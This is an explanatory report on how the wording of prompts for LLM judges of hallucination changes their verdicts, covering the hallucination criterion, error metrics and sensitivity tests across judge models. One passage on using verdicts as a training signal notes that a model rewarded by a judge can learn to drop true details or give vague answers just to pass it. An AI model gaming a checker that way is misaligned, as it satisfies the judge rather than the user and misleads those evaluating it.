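# Prompt wording in LLM-based hallucination detection: measuring its effect and choosing prompts automatically

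## What an LLM judge of hallucinations does and what its prompt contains

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers a request by generating words one after another. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it reads well but is false or has no basis in the document the user asked about. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, use the term for output that is incorrect or that conflicts with the user's input or the rest of the conversation.

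Two test items in Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the range of errors a judge has to catch. In one, a model listed three important inventions of the twentieth century: the airplane, the automobile and a "chromoflare device", which does not exist. A judge needs knowledge of the world to catch this error. In the other, a model summarised a news report of three deaths and put the number at four, which a judge can catch using only the report.

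People can check text for hallucinations, but this is slow and costs money, so developers often use another language model instead. This model, called an LLM judge, receives a text and an instruction and returns a verdict on the text, usually one label from a short fixed list. The full instruction is called the detection prompt, and the judge's verdicts depend partly on its wording.

### What the judge compares the answer with

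Whether an answer counts as hallucinated depends on the available evidence. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, treats hallucination as a property of the input, the answer, the evidence and the unit being judged, taken together. That unit may be a complete answer, a single claim or a span of text. Adding a true detail that the source lacks makes an answer unfaithful, because faithfulness requires the source to support every claim. The detail doesn't make the answer factually incorrect, because factual correctness requires only that no specific claim is false and nothing contradicts the reference.

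Some judges get a source text. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark, the judge checks a long answer against a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Others get a short reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave their judges the answer key of a quiz-style dataset. Some judges get neither. Ren and colleagues took 400 real conversations between people and chatbots, 800 questions and replies in all, and gave the judge only the question and the reply, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training for everything else.

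### A short prompt taken apart

The prompt that Ren and colleagues used is a few lines long and begins by assigning the judge the role of an expert in hallucination detection. It then gives the **criterion**, the rule for what counts as a hallucination, which is content that "conflicts with the input, the model's own context, or known facts". A task sentence follows, then the two permitted labels, "Hallucination" and "No Hallucination", then blanks for the user's question and the generated answer. The last line is "Label:", after which the judge writes its verdict. The prompt is a template, so a program fills the blanks with each of the 800 question-answer pairs in turn and the other words stay the same.

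The prompt has no slot for evidence beyond the question. To check an answer against a source, it would need a slot for the source and a sentence saying how much authority the source has. Liu and colleagues include both in their prompt for answers based on a document, and specify that information missing from the document counts as a hallucination even if it might be true.

The **answer format** here is a bare label. Valjakka and colleagues required a machine-readable record containing a 0 or 1 and a confidence between 0 and 1. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a study of compact hallucination detectors, the LLM judges produce a single token, True or False, and the researchers use the probability of True as a suspicion score. A written confidence is part of the judge's generated text, whereas a token probability comes from the calculation that selects the word. With either number,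 the user can decide afterwards how much suspicion is enough to reject an answer, but a bare label already has the judge's implicit threshold built in.

Ren and colleagues gave no **worked examples**. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared prompts with zero, four and fourteen examples on the related task of marking answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Two of the examples use the same arithmetic question, whose correct answer is 25. One response reaches 25 and is labelled TRUE, and the other gives 21 and is labelled FALSE. Examples like these show the judge how to format its output and what separates a TRUE response from a FALSE one.

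The longest of those prompts adds a **request for reasoning** in five steps: find the final claim, compare it with the true answer, check the argument that leads to it, decide on a verdict, and output only the verdict. The third step also makes the criterion stricter, because one critical error in the argument fails the whole response even if the final answer looks right. Comparing this prompt with a bare one therefore measures the combined effect of the reasoning request and the stricter criterion.

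The last part of the prompt is the **rule for doubtful cases**, which many prompts leave out. It determines whether an honest "I am not sure" passes or fails. The short prompt of Ren and colleagues has no such rule, so the judge has to decide without one. Two of the three main prompts that Valjakka and colleagues wrote tell the judge to accept a vague answer if it doesn't contradict the reference or give a false specific detail. In *CHORD* (2026), another detection study, the judge has a third label, abstention, which the researchers then merge with "correct". The long exam-marking prompt tells the judge to fail any response with a missing part.

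### The same request in other words

The task sentence in the short prompt tells the judge to "detect if the answer given to the user prompt is a hallucination". Here are three invented alternatives:

- Decide whether the answer given to the user prompt is a hallucination.
- Is the answer given to the user prompt a hallucination?
- Check whether the answer given to the user prompt contains a hallucination.

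Most people would take all of these to mean the same thing, though the last one could be read slightly differently. If a long answer has one wrong date, it contains a hallucination, but a careful reader might hesitate to say that the whole answer *is* one.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) builds a benchmark from such variants. Two of its instructions for checking a statement are "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." An automatic audit confirms that paired instructions allow the same labels and that YES never switches meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues state as an assumption that paired wordings call for the same judgment, which the audit cannot confirm.

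A flip is a change in the judge's verdict on an item when only the wording of the prompt changes. Prompt sensitivity is how much verdicts, or accuracy, change under such rewording.

### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from people. In an invented example, a judge using prompt A checks 200 answers, of which 40 are hallucinated and 160 are sound. The judge "flags" an answer when it calls the answer hallucinated.

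| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 30 | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Sound | 16 (false alarms) | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Suppose that a reworded prompt, B, makes the same judge flag more answers as hallucinated. The judge now catches 36 of the 40 hallucinated answers but raises 32 false alarms, so at least 22 verdicts have changed.

| Measure | What it counts | Prompt A | Prompt B |
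|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Sound answers that the judge flags | 16/160 = 10% | 32/160 = 20% |
| Miss rate | Hallucinated answers that the judge passes | 10/40 = 25% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Recall | Hallucinated answers that the judge catches | 30/40 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Precision | Flagged answers that really are hallucinated | 30/46 = 65% | 36/68 = 53% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 70% | 67% |
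| Accuracy | Verdicts that match the labels | 174/200 = 87% | 164/200 = 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of sound answers passed | 82.5% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.62 | 0.55 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy can be high even for a judge that detects no hallucinations. A judge that passed every answer in this set would score 80%, because 160 of the 200 answers contain no hallucinations, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its kappa zero.

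Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. With prompt A, the judge flags 23% of answers as hallucinated, and the labels mark 20%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, the two would agree on "hallucinated" in 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of cases and on "sound" in 0.77 × 0.80 = 61.6%, a total of 66.2%. Actual agreement is 87%. Kappa is the judge's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, or (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.62.

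Prompt B has higher balanced accuracy but lower F1, accuracy and kappa. Which prompt is better depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

Judges that return a score can also be measured by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a sound one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

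Models with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On answers based on a source document, Liu and colleagues found two models with a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. One, from Perplexity, missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, while OpenAI's gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and had a false-alarm rate of 28.8%. Names for these errors also vary between papers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which this report calls a miss.

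Human annotators do not always agree with each other, so a judge can hardly be expected to match their labels perfectly. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, two people with access to reference answers independently labelled 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.81. In a study by Ren and colleagues, three annotators labelled real conversations and reached 0.59 on Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators.

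In October 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 77% to 83% across five types of hallucination. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking test, judges that saw the true answer averaged 96.5% plain accuracy. That higher figure is probably inflated, because the judges' own near-unanimous votes supplied 553 of the 600 labels used to measure it.

### What people use the verdicts for

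The most visible use of LLM judges is in benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by scores from automated judges, with separate leaderboards for answers based on a supplied document and answers from memory. Researchers also use judges' verdicts as labels to test other hallucination detectors, as in *CHORD*, which uses GPT-4o as the judge.

In the invented example, switching from prompt A to prompt B raises the share of flagged answers from 23% to 34%, even though the answers are the same. A reader who saw only these percentages would conclude that the model had become less reliable. Wording affects rankings less, as long as one judge with one prompt scores every model, but a new prompt may still lead the judge to flag one model's style more than another's. Even a small effect of this kind could change a ranking, since second and third place on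 the FACTS leaderboard were only 0.3 points apart in December 2025. When the judge's verdicts are used as labels for evaluating detectors, a shift in those verdicts favors whichever detector makes the same mistakes as the judge.

A judge can also check the output of a running system. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a report-writing pipeline that uses a judge to look for hallucinations in the extracted information. Adding the judge raised average accuracy by around 2% but increased processing time from 317.5 seconds to as much as 905.1 seconds, and the developers advise against using it when speed matters. The case for checking is stronger when programs act on each other's output because, as Belikova and Rykov point out, one unsupported statement can pass into a tool, a memory store or another agent.

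Hallucinations may be much rarer in such a system than in a test set. If 100 of 2,000 answers are hallucinated and the judge keeps the error rates from the table, prompt A flags 265 answers, of which 75 are real hallucinations. Prompt B flags 470, of which 90 are real. Switching from prompt A to prompt B could therefore nearly double the reviewers' work, and the team might mistake the increase for a fault in the product. A change that makes the judge more lenient is harder to notice because the only sign is fewer flagged answers.

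Verdicts can also serve as a training signal. The developer rewards a model for answers that the judge passes, and training makes such answers more likely. This can teach the model to leave out true details if the judge starts to flag those that the source lacks, or to give vague answers if the judge passes all of them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* guards against vague answers in scoring by disqualifying responses that do not fulfil the user's request before any check against the document. A benchmark team that discovers a bad prompt can correct it and run the judge again on the stored answers, but a developer who has already trained a model on the verdicts must also retrain the model.

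## Telling the judge what counts as a hallucination

The criterion has the largest documented effect of any part of a detection prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues switched between faithfulness and factual correctness as the criterion and kept the prompt's layout, their main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, changed its verdict on roughly a third of 900 answers. When they changed the layout and kept the criterion, 4% of verdicts changed in one comparison and 10% in the other. Both criteria lead to the same label, "hallucination", so a prompt writer can easily ask for one while wanting the other.

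### Two criteria and four answers

Let *a* be an answer, R the reference answers that come with the question, and c a single claim in *a*. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts c. Valjakka and colleagues define the criteria as follows:

- Faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c with R ⊭ c.
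- Factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or with verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c).

The last condition means that c is a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, and is false. The criteria differ on claims that the reference does not cover. Under factual correctness, the judge has to work out whether such a claim is true.

Take an invented question, "Which river flows through Vienna?", with the reference answer "The Danube".

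| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The Danube. | Sound | Sound |
| The Rhine. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The Danube, which flows into the Baltic Sea. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The Danube, which also flows through Budapest. | Hallucinated | Sound |

Of these four, only the last answer, which is correct and adds a true detail that the reference lacks, gets different verdicts for faithfulness and factual correctness. The Baltic answer fails on both, but a judge applying faithfulness only has to notice that the reference mentions no sea, while a judge applying factual correctness has to know that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

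According to their formulas, the two criteria also differ on vague claims. "A river that people there are very fond of" has no support in the reference, but it contains no specific detail that could be false. "I am not sure" makes no claim about the river, so it passes under both criteria.

Other benchmarks define hallucination differently. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators use the label "no hallucination" for an answer that is sound apart from some partly inaccurate information, and they mark the wrong passage separately. The Baltic answer would probably get that label. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries, has separate labels for content that the source lacks but that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports ("benign") and for cases on which people disagree ("questionable"). A judge would need a different criterion for each of these datasets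 to match its labels.

### What happened when the criterion changed

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three public sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and then Wikipedia or a web search if needed, and found that 401 were hallucinated and 499 were not. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, a kappa of 0.808.

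Seven judges then labelled the same answers with three prompts:

- The first prompt, p1, uses faithfulness. It defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbids outside knowledge.
- The second, p2, uses factual correctness. It warns the judge that "'Absent from reference' is NOT the same as 'contradicted by reference'" and sets out a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions. It doesn't forbid outside knowledge, because the judge needs it to check details that the reference lacks.
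- The third, p3, keeps the criterion of p2 and adds rules for unusual cases. If the reference itself is "unknown" or a refusal, for example, any confident specific answer counts as a hallucination.

The table shows each judge's total errors across the three generators, and kappa for one of them, Mistral-7B. Each arrow points from the p1 figure to the p2 figure.

| Judge | False alarms (499 sound answers) | Misses (401 hallucinated answers) | Kappa on Mistral-7B's answers |
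|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

The most extreme case is GPT-5.4 on Mistral-7B's answers. With p1, it flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers and missed no hallucinations. It therefore flagged 297 of 300 answers, so its verdicts gave almost no information about factual correctness. With p2, it flagged 40 of the sound answers and missed 17 hallucinations. A test with p1 alone would have made GPT-5.4 look useless for this task.

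Agreement with the human labels rose in 19 of the 21 pairings of judge and generator, but every judge missed more hallucinations with p2 than with p1. A likely reason is that judging factual correctness takes more knowledge. With p1, a judge can catch an invented date because it is not in the reference, while with p2 it has to recognise that the date is wrong. For the four commercial judges, the increase in missed hallucinations was small compared with the drop in false alarms.

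The wording did not consistently help Llama-3-8B. Its kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.470 on Gemma-2-9B's answers, but fell from 0.370 to 0.303 on its own answers and also fell on Mistral-7B's, where it passed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers. A wording that helps most judges can therefore hurt another. Before the main test, Valjakka and colleagues gave the seven judges six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition, and every judge got all six right. Llama-3-8B could therefore apply the rule to these simple cases, but not reliably to the longer answers that models produce.

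Other evidence suggests that small judges follow a written criterion only loosely. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B grade answers to medical questions against criteria written by clinicians. They then used another model to reverse the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The judge often missed changes in the answers too, reversing its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs when the researchers replaced an answer that met the criterion with one that violated it. But Qwen2.5-7B doesn't ignore criteria altogether, since its false alarms fell from 278 to 95 when Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion.

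### Why two strong judges read one prompt differently

With p1, GPT-5.4 raised 381 false alarms and Claude Opus 4.7 raised 84. These counts are based on factual correctness, which is not the standard that p1 sets. GPT-5.4 may have followed the prompt more literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 perhaps used its background knowledge to accept additions that were true. Valjakka and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they have no human faithfulness labels to show which judge applied p1 more accurately.

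Judges differ in how far they defer to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against the reference they were given. For example, the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judge should then accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

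On science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, roughly chance. GPT-5, released in 2025, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem nearly disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's prior beliefs, which suggests that the cause was a conflict with those beliefs rather than difficulty understanding the task. More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for reasoning did not solve it. An instruction such as "use the reference answer as ground truth" can therefore affect judges differently, and testing is the only way to find out how a particular judge responds.

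### Separating the criterion from the layout

Prompt p2 has a different criterion from p1, but it is also longer and has numbered rules and a decision tree, any of which might have helped. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the format, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short prompt with the factual-correctness criterion and a structured prompt with the faithfulness criterion. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four combinations of criterion and format, in a single run with the items mixed together. The table gives each combination's kappa with the human labels.

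| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 (p1) | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 (p2) |

Most of the gain came from the criterion for what counts as a hallucination. The short factual-correctness prompt has no decision tree and defines a hallucination in two sentences, the second of which is "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." Replacing p1 with this prompt raised kappa by 0.305. Adding the structure of p2 raised it by another 0.025 (95% confidence interval zero to 0.053).

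Adding structure made the faithfulness prompt worse by this measure, raising false alarms from 266 to 317. A clearer layout may help the judge apply whatever rule the prompt contains. The judge would then have applied faithfulness more strictly, which moved its verdicts further from labels based on factual correctness.

Repeating a run can shift kappa more than changing the layout does. On Llama-3-8B's answers, p2 reached a kappa of 0.756 in the main experiment and 0.811 in this one, with the same judge and wording.

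The longer p3 brought no consistent gain either. It beat p2 in only 6 of the 21 pairings of judge and generator, and for GPT-5-mini the differences in kappa ranged from −0.012 to +0.020, too small to distinguish from chance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff similarly found that design choices rarely affected accuracy in their exam-marking test. More detailed prompts did lower leniency, their term for the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from the stricter criterion in their longest prompt.

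### Removing the true additions

If p1 causes false alarms because sound answers contain details that the reference lacks, deleting those details should eliminate the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took all 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce each one to its core by deleting words, without adding, changing or reordering any. Human checkers, who could not see the judge's verdicts, rejected two of the shortened answers. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

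GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with p1. The false-alarm rate was 52.9% for the full answers (73 of 138) and 23.2% for the shortened ones (32 of 138). Forty-five answers changed from flagged to passed, and four changed from passed to flagged. In one of the 45, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". The judge flagged the full answer, which named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, but passed the version without the addition.

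The additions therefore cause many, but not all, of the false alarms. Even after the deletions, the judge flagged almost a quarter of the answers that two people had considered sound. Some shortened answers may still have contained extra material, since the checkers only confirmed that the core answer was still there.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested a simpler model, trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. They applied faithfulness with no judgment, counting an answer as hallucinated unless the model found that it followed from the reference. This flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers, more than even GPT-5.4 did with p1.

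This matters for research on other detection methods. Valjakka and colleagues list five earlier studies that labelled answers by how closely they matched a reference, using word overlap, similarity scores or a language model. A detector that scores well on such labels predicts departures from the reference well, but those departures may not be factual errors.

### Limits of the result

The human labels follow the factual-correctness criterion, and p2 restates the annotators' rules, so it is not surprising that p2 matched their labels better than p1 did. The experiment is good evidence that the criterion controls the verdicts of most judges, but it doesn't establish that p2 is better for every purpose, and p1 might well have matched faithfulness labels better.

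The material is also narrow. All the questions are in English, with reference answers of a few words or a sentence. The answers being judged come from three small models that were already old when the study appeared. The main results use one annotator's labels, and the researchers did not record how often the annotators had to consult outside sources. On TruthfulQA, agreement between the two annotators was only 0.690 (kappa).

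Longer answers were harder to judge. The generators' length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. With p2, GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.80 on the complete answers and 0.53 on the truncated ones. Length seems to matter more than truncation. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Current models often write far longer answers, so judges may make more errors on those answers than this study found. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, p2 kept its advantage on both complete and truncated answers.

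### When faithfulness is the right target

A reader of a summary usually wants to know what the document contains, so a true statement from elsewhere is out of place. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) wrote that "hallucinations are not necessarily erroneous", and they assessed whether the source supported a summary separately from whether the summary was true. Their annotators first marked content that the source did not support, then used Wikipedia or Google to check whether the 1,869 summaries with such content were true.

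Faithfulness also suits retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls an answer with no support in the collection a "grounding violation", even if the answer happens to be correct. The model has answered from its training instead of the documents, which will produce a confident falsehood whenever what it learned is wrong. A test of factual correctness would not reveal this problem on questions about well-known facts, because the model usually answers those correctly from training. The researchers measure it by asking questions whose answers they know are missing from the collection, so that any answer is a violation.

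Some cases need more than a choice between the two criteria. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Both formal definitions above count it as a hallucination because they give the reference priority over the outside world. That rule is sensible for a quiz with a reliable answer key, but not if the key is out of date. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that any definition of hallucination must specify which source decides what is true, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict.

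### Writing the criterion down first

The practical lesson is to settle the criterion before tuning any prompt. A written criterion should cover at least these cases:

- The evidence is silent about a claim that is true, or that nobody can easily check.
- The main answer is right but a side detail is wrong.
- The answer is vague, incomplete or an admission of uncertainty.
- The reference is out of date, or is itself "unknown".

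It helps to define both labels. In the prompt that Liu and colleagues use for contradictions of real-world fact, the hallucination label requires reliable evidence that a claim is false. The other label covers answers whose claims only lack support, are matters of opinion or are hard to check. Their prompt for answers based on a document instead treats claims that the document doesn't support as hallucinations.

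Examples can make the criterion clearer, but extra text doesn't always help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 expert-written criteria for grading AI research assistants, including concrete examples in the criteria raised agreement between LLM judges and people by 2% to 4%. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15% to 20%.

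The next step is to collect borderline answers and have two people label them independently. If they disagree on an answer, the criterion probably has a gap, and they should amend it before labelling more. The answers should come from the system the judge will check, because invented answers may be too easy. Llama-3-8B passed all six of the simple cases and then missed 260 of 401 real hallucinations.

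The labels need to be checked against the intended definition of hallucination before tuning. A prompt optimiser, a program that proposes prompts and keeps those that score best on labelled items, cannot detect that the labels apply the wrong criterion. If the annotators wrongly marked true additions as hallucinations, the optimiser will favour prompts that make the judge do the same, because those prompts score higher.

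## Measuring how far a rewording changes the verdicts

A judge should change some of its verdicts when the criterion changes but none when only the wording changes, so every change in the second case counts against it. However, a judge can also return different verdicts on the same prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the likeliest word, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the output. If a judge changes 12 verdicts in 100 after a rewording but would have changed 9 on a second run of the old prompt, the rewording explains very little of the change.

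### Four calls per item

Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the two causes in JudgeSense by sending each item to the judge four times: twice under template A and twice under template B, which asks for the same thing in other words. The item stays identical to the last character. They then compute two rates of agreement:

- JSS, the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of items that get the same verdict under A and B.
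- JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when one template runs twice, averaged over the two templates.

Prompt sensitivity is measured by ΔJSS = JSS − JSS_rep, where JSS is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the template is reworded, and JSS_rep is the share that stay the same when one template is run twice. ΔJSS is negative when rewording changes more verdicts than repeating does. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on all 250 factuality statements when a template was run twice, and on 95.6% of them when the template changed. Its ΔJSS is therefore −0.044, which corresponds to 11 of the 250 statements.

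Neither rate uses the correct answers, so a team can run this test on its own unlabelled data. The test needs a rule for replies that contain no usable verdict. JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement and leaves out items that the provider's system refused to process.

### Why an erratic judge can look stable

The subtraction has a weakness, which the algebra makes plain. For one item, let p_k be the probability of verdict k under template A and q_k its probability under template B. Two calls under A agree with probability Σp_k², two calls under B agree with probability Σq_k², and one call under each agree with probability Σp_k q_k. The expected difference is therefore

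Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

If template A always produces YES on an item and template B always produces NO, repeat agreement is 1, agreement across the templates is 0, and the loss is 1. If the same judge, at a higher temperature, answers YES 70% of the time under A and 30% under B, repeat agreement falls to 0.58, agreement across the templates rises to 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.16. The rewording still reverses the more likely verdict, but the loss is smaller because verdicts now also vary between runs of the same template.

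When DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 rated summaries for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, its agreement across wordings was 0.628 and its repeat agreement was 0.630. The judge gave a different rating to more than a third of the summaries even when the same prompt was repeated, so the loss of only 0.002 doesn't show that its ratings are stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. This cut-off leaves the average loss on factuality at 0.057 but raises the average loss on coherence from 0.158 to 0.181.

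The way a program calls the judge can have the same effect. The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that manages a model's calls), which sent the items in batches of fifty. On factuality, repeat agreement fell from 1.000 to 0.910 and agreement across wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900, so the measured loss shrank from 0.044 to 0.010. The harness made the judge less consistent on both measures, but the loss alone would suggest that it had made the judge steadier.

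Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, deliberately varied the amount of noise. Their judges picked the better of two answers, and the main temperature experiment used 40 items, 48 wordings, both orders of the answers and four calls for each combination. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls would disagree from 0.354 to 0.006. The variation due to wording, after correction for noise, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Raw agreement between wordings also rose, from 0.57 to 0.71, so by this simpler measure the judge had become less sensitive to its prompt. A likely explanation is that each wording makes the judge slightly favour one answer, and that randomness partly hides this preference at temperature 1, while at temperature 0 the judge picks the favoured answer almost every time. The variation due to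 wording also increased in further tests on 320 new items and 24 new wordings.

Leaving out the repeat baseline causes the opposite error, overstating the effect of wording. As a control, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen identical prompts but labeled them as different wordings in their records, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected measure gave an effect of 0.041 and the corrected measure gave −0.005.

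### Results for twenty-five judges

The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items in four tasks. In the factuality task, the judge answers YES or NO to whether a statement is correct. The 250 statements come from TruthfulQA, and half are false. In the coherence task, the judge rates 250 summaries from 1 to 5. In the other two tasks, it chooses the more relevant of two passages (250 items) or the better of two responses (130 items). Each task has five prompt templates, and each item appears under two of them.

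Across the judges with usable results, the average loss was 0.057 on factuality, 0.181 on coherence, 0.045 on choosing between responses and 0.034 on choosing between passages. The factuality figure means that a rewording produced about six more disagreements per hundred statements than a repeat did. Individual judges ranged widely around these averages:

| Judge | Factuality: repeat | Factuality: reworded | Loss | Coherence: repeat | Coherence: reworded | Loss |
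|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.848 | 0.110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.012 | 0.630 | 0.628 | not usable |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.016 | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.062 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.114 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Magistral Small | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.140 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.124 |

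Gemma 4 and DeepSeek have the same loss on factuality, but DeepSeek's repeat agreement is right at the cut-off, and it changed its verdict on one statement in ten when given the same prompt again. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, repeated its coherence ratings perfectly but changed a third of them when the instruction changed, so running the same prompt twice would not have revealed the problem.

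Newer and larger models don't reliably lose less. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost far less on factuality than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.016 against 0.100), but Meta's Llama 4 Scout lost more than the older Llama 3.3 70B (0.102 against 0.048). Qwen3 lost 0.060 at 8 billion parameters, 0.042 at 14 billion and 0.044 at 32 billion.

Coherence is worse mainly because it is rated on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, not far above the loss for factuality. A developer who asks a judge to rate hallucination from 1 to 5 should therefore expect more flips than with a yes-or-no label, though most will be by a single point. However, a yes-or-no label can hide the effect of a rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of YES from 95% to 55%, YES is still the more likely verdict, so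 at temperature zero the test records perfect agreement.

The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others, and counting each model as separate evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. Treating each vendor, rather than each model, as the independent unit makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Rewording still causes a detectable loss on all four tasks, but this means little because the formula above gives a loss above zero whenever two prompts differ at all in effect. The more useful test is whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss the researchers considered important in practice.

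Factuality and coherence pass that test, and choosing between responses falls just short. The 95% interval for choosing between passages runs from about 0.01 to 0.06, which is too wide to tell either way. The researchers set the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

### The template that reversed YES

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after review. One of its factuality templates asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer NO if the response was accurate. In the other templates, YES meant accurate. The first version therefore recorded a changed verdict when a judge answered both kinds of template correctly.

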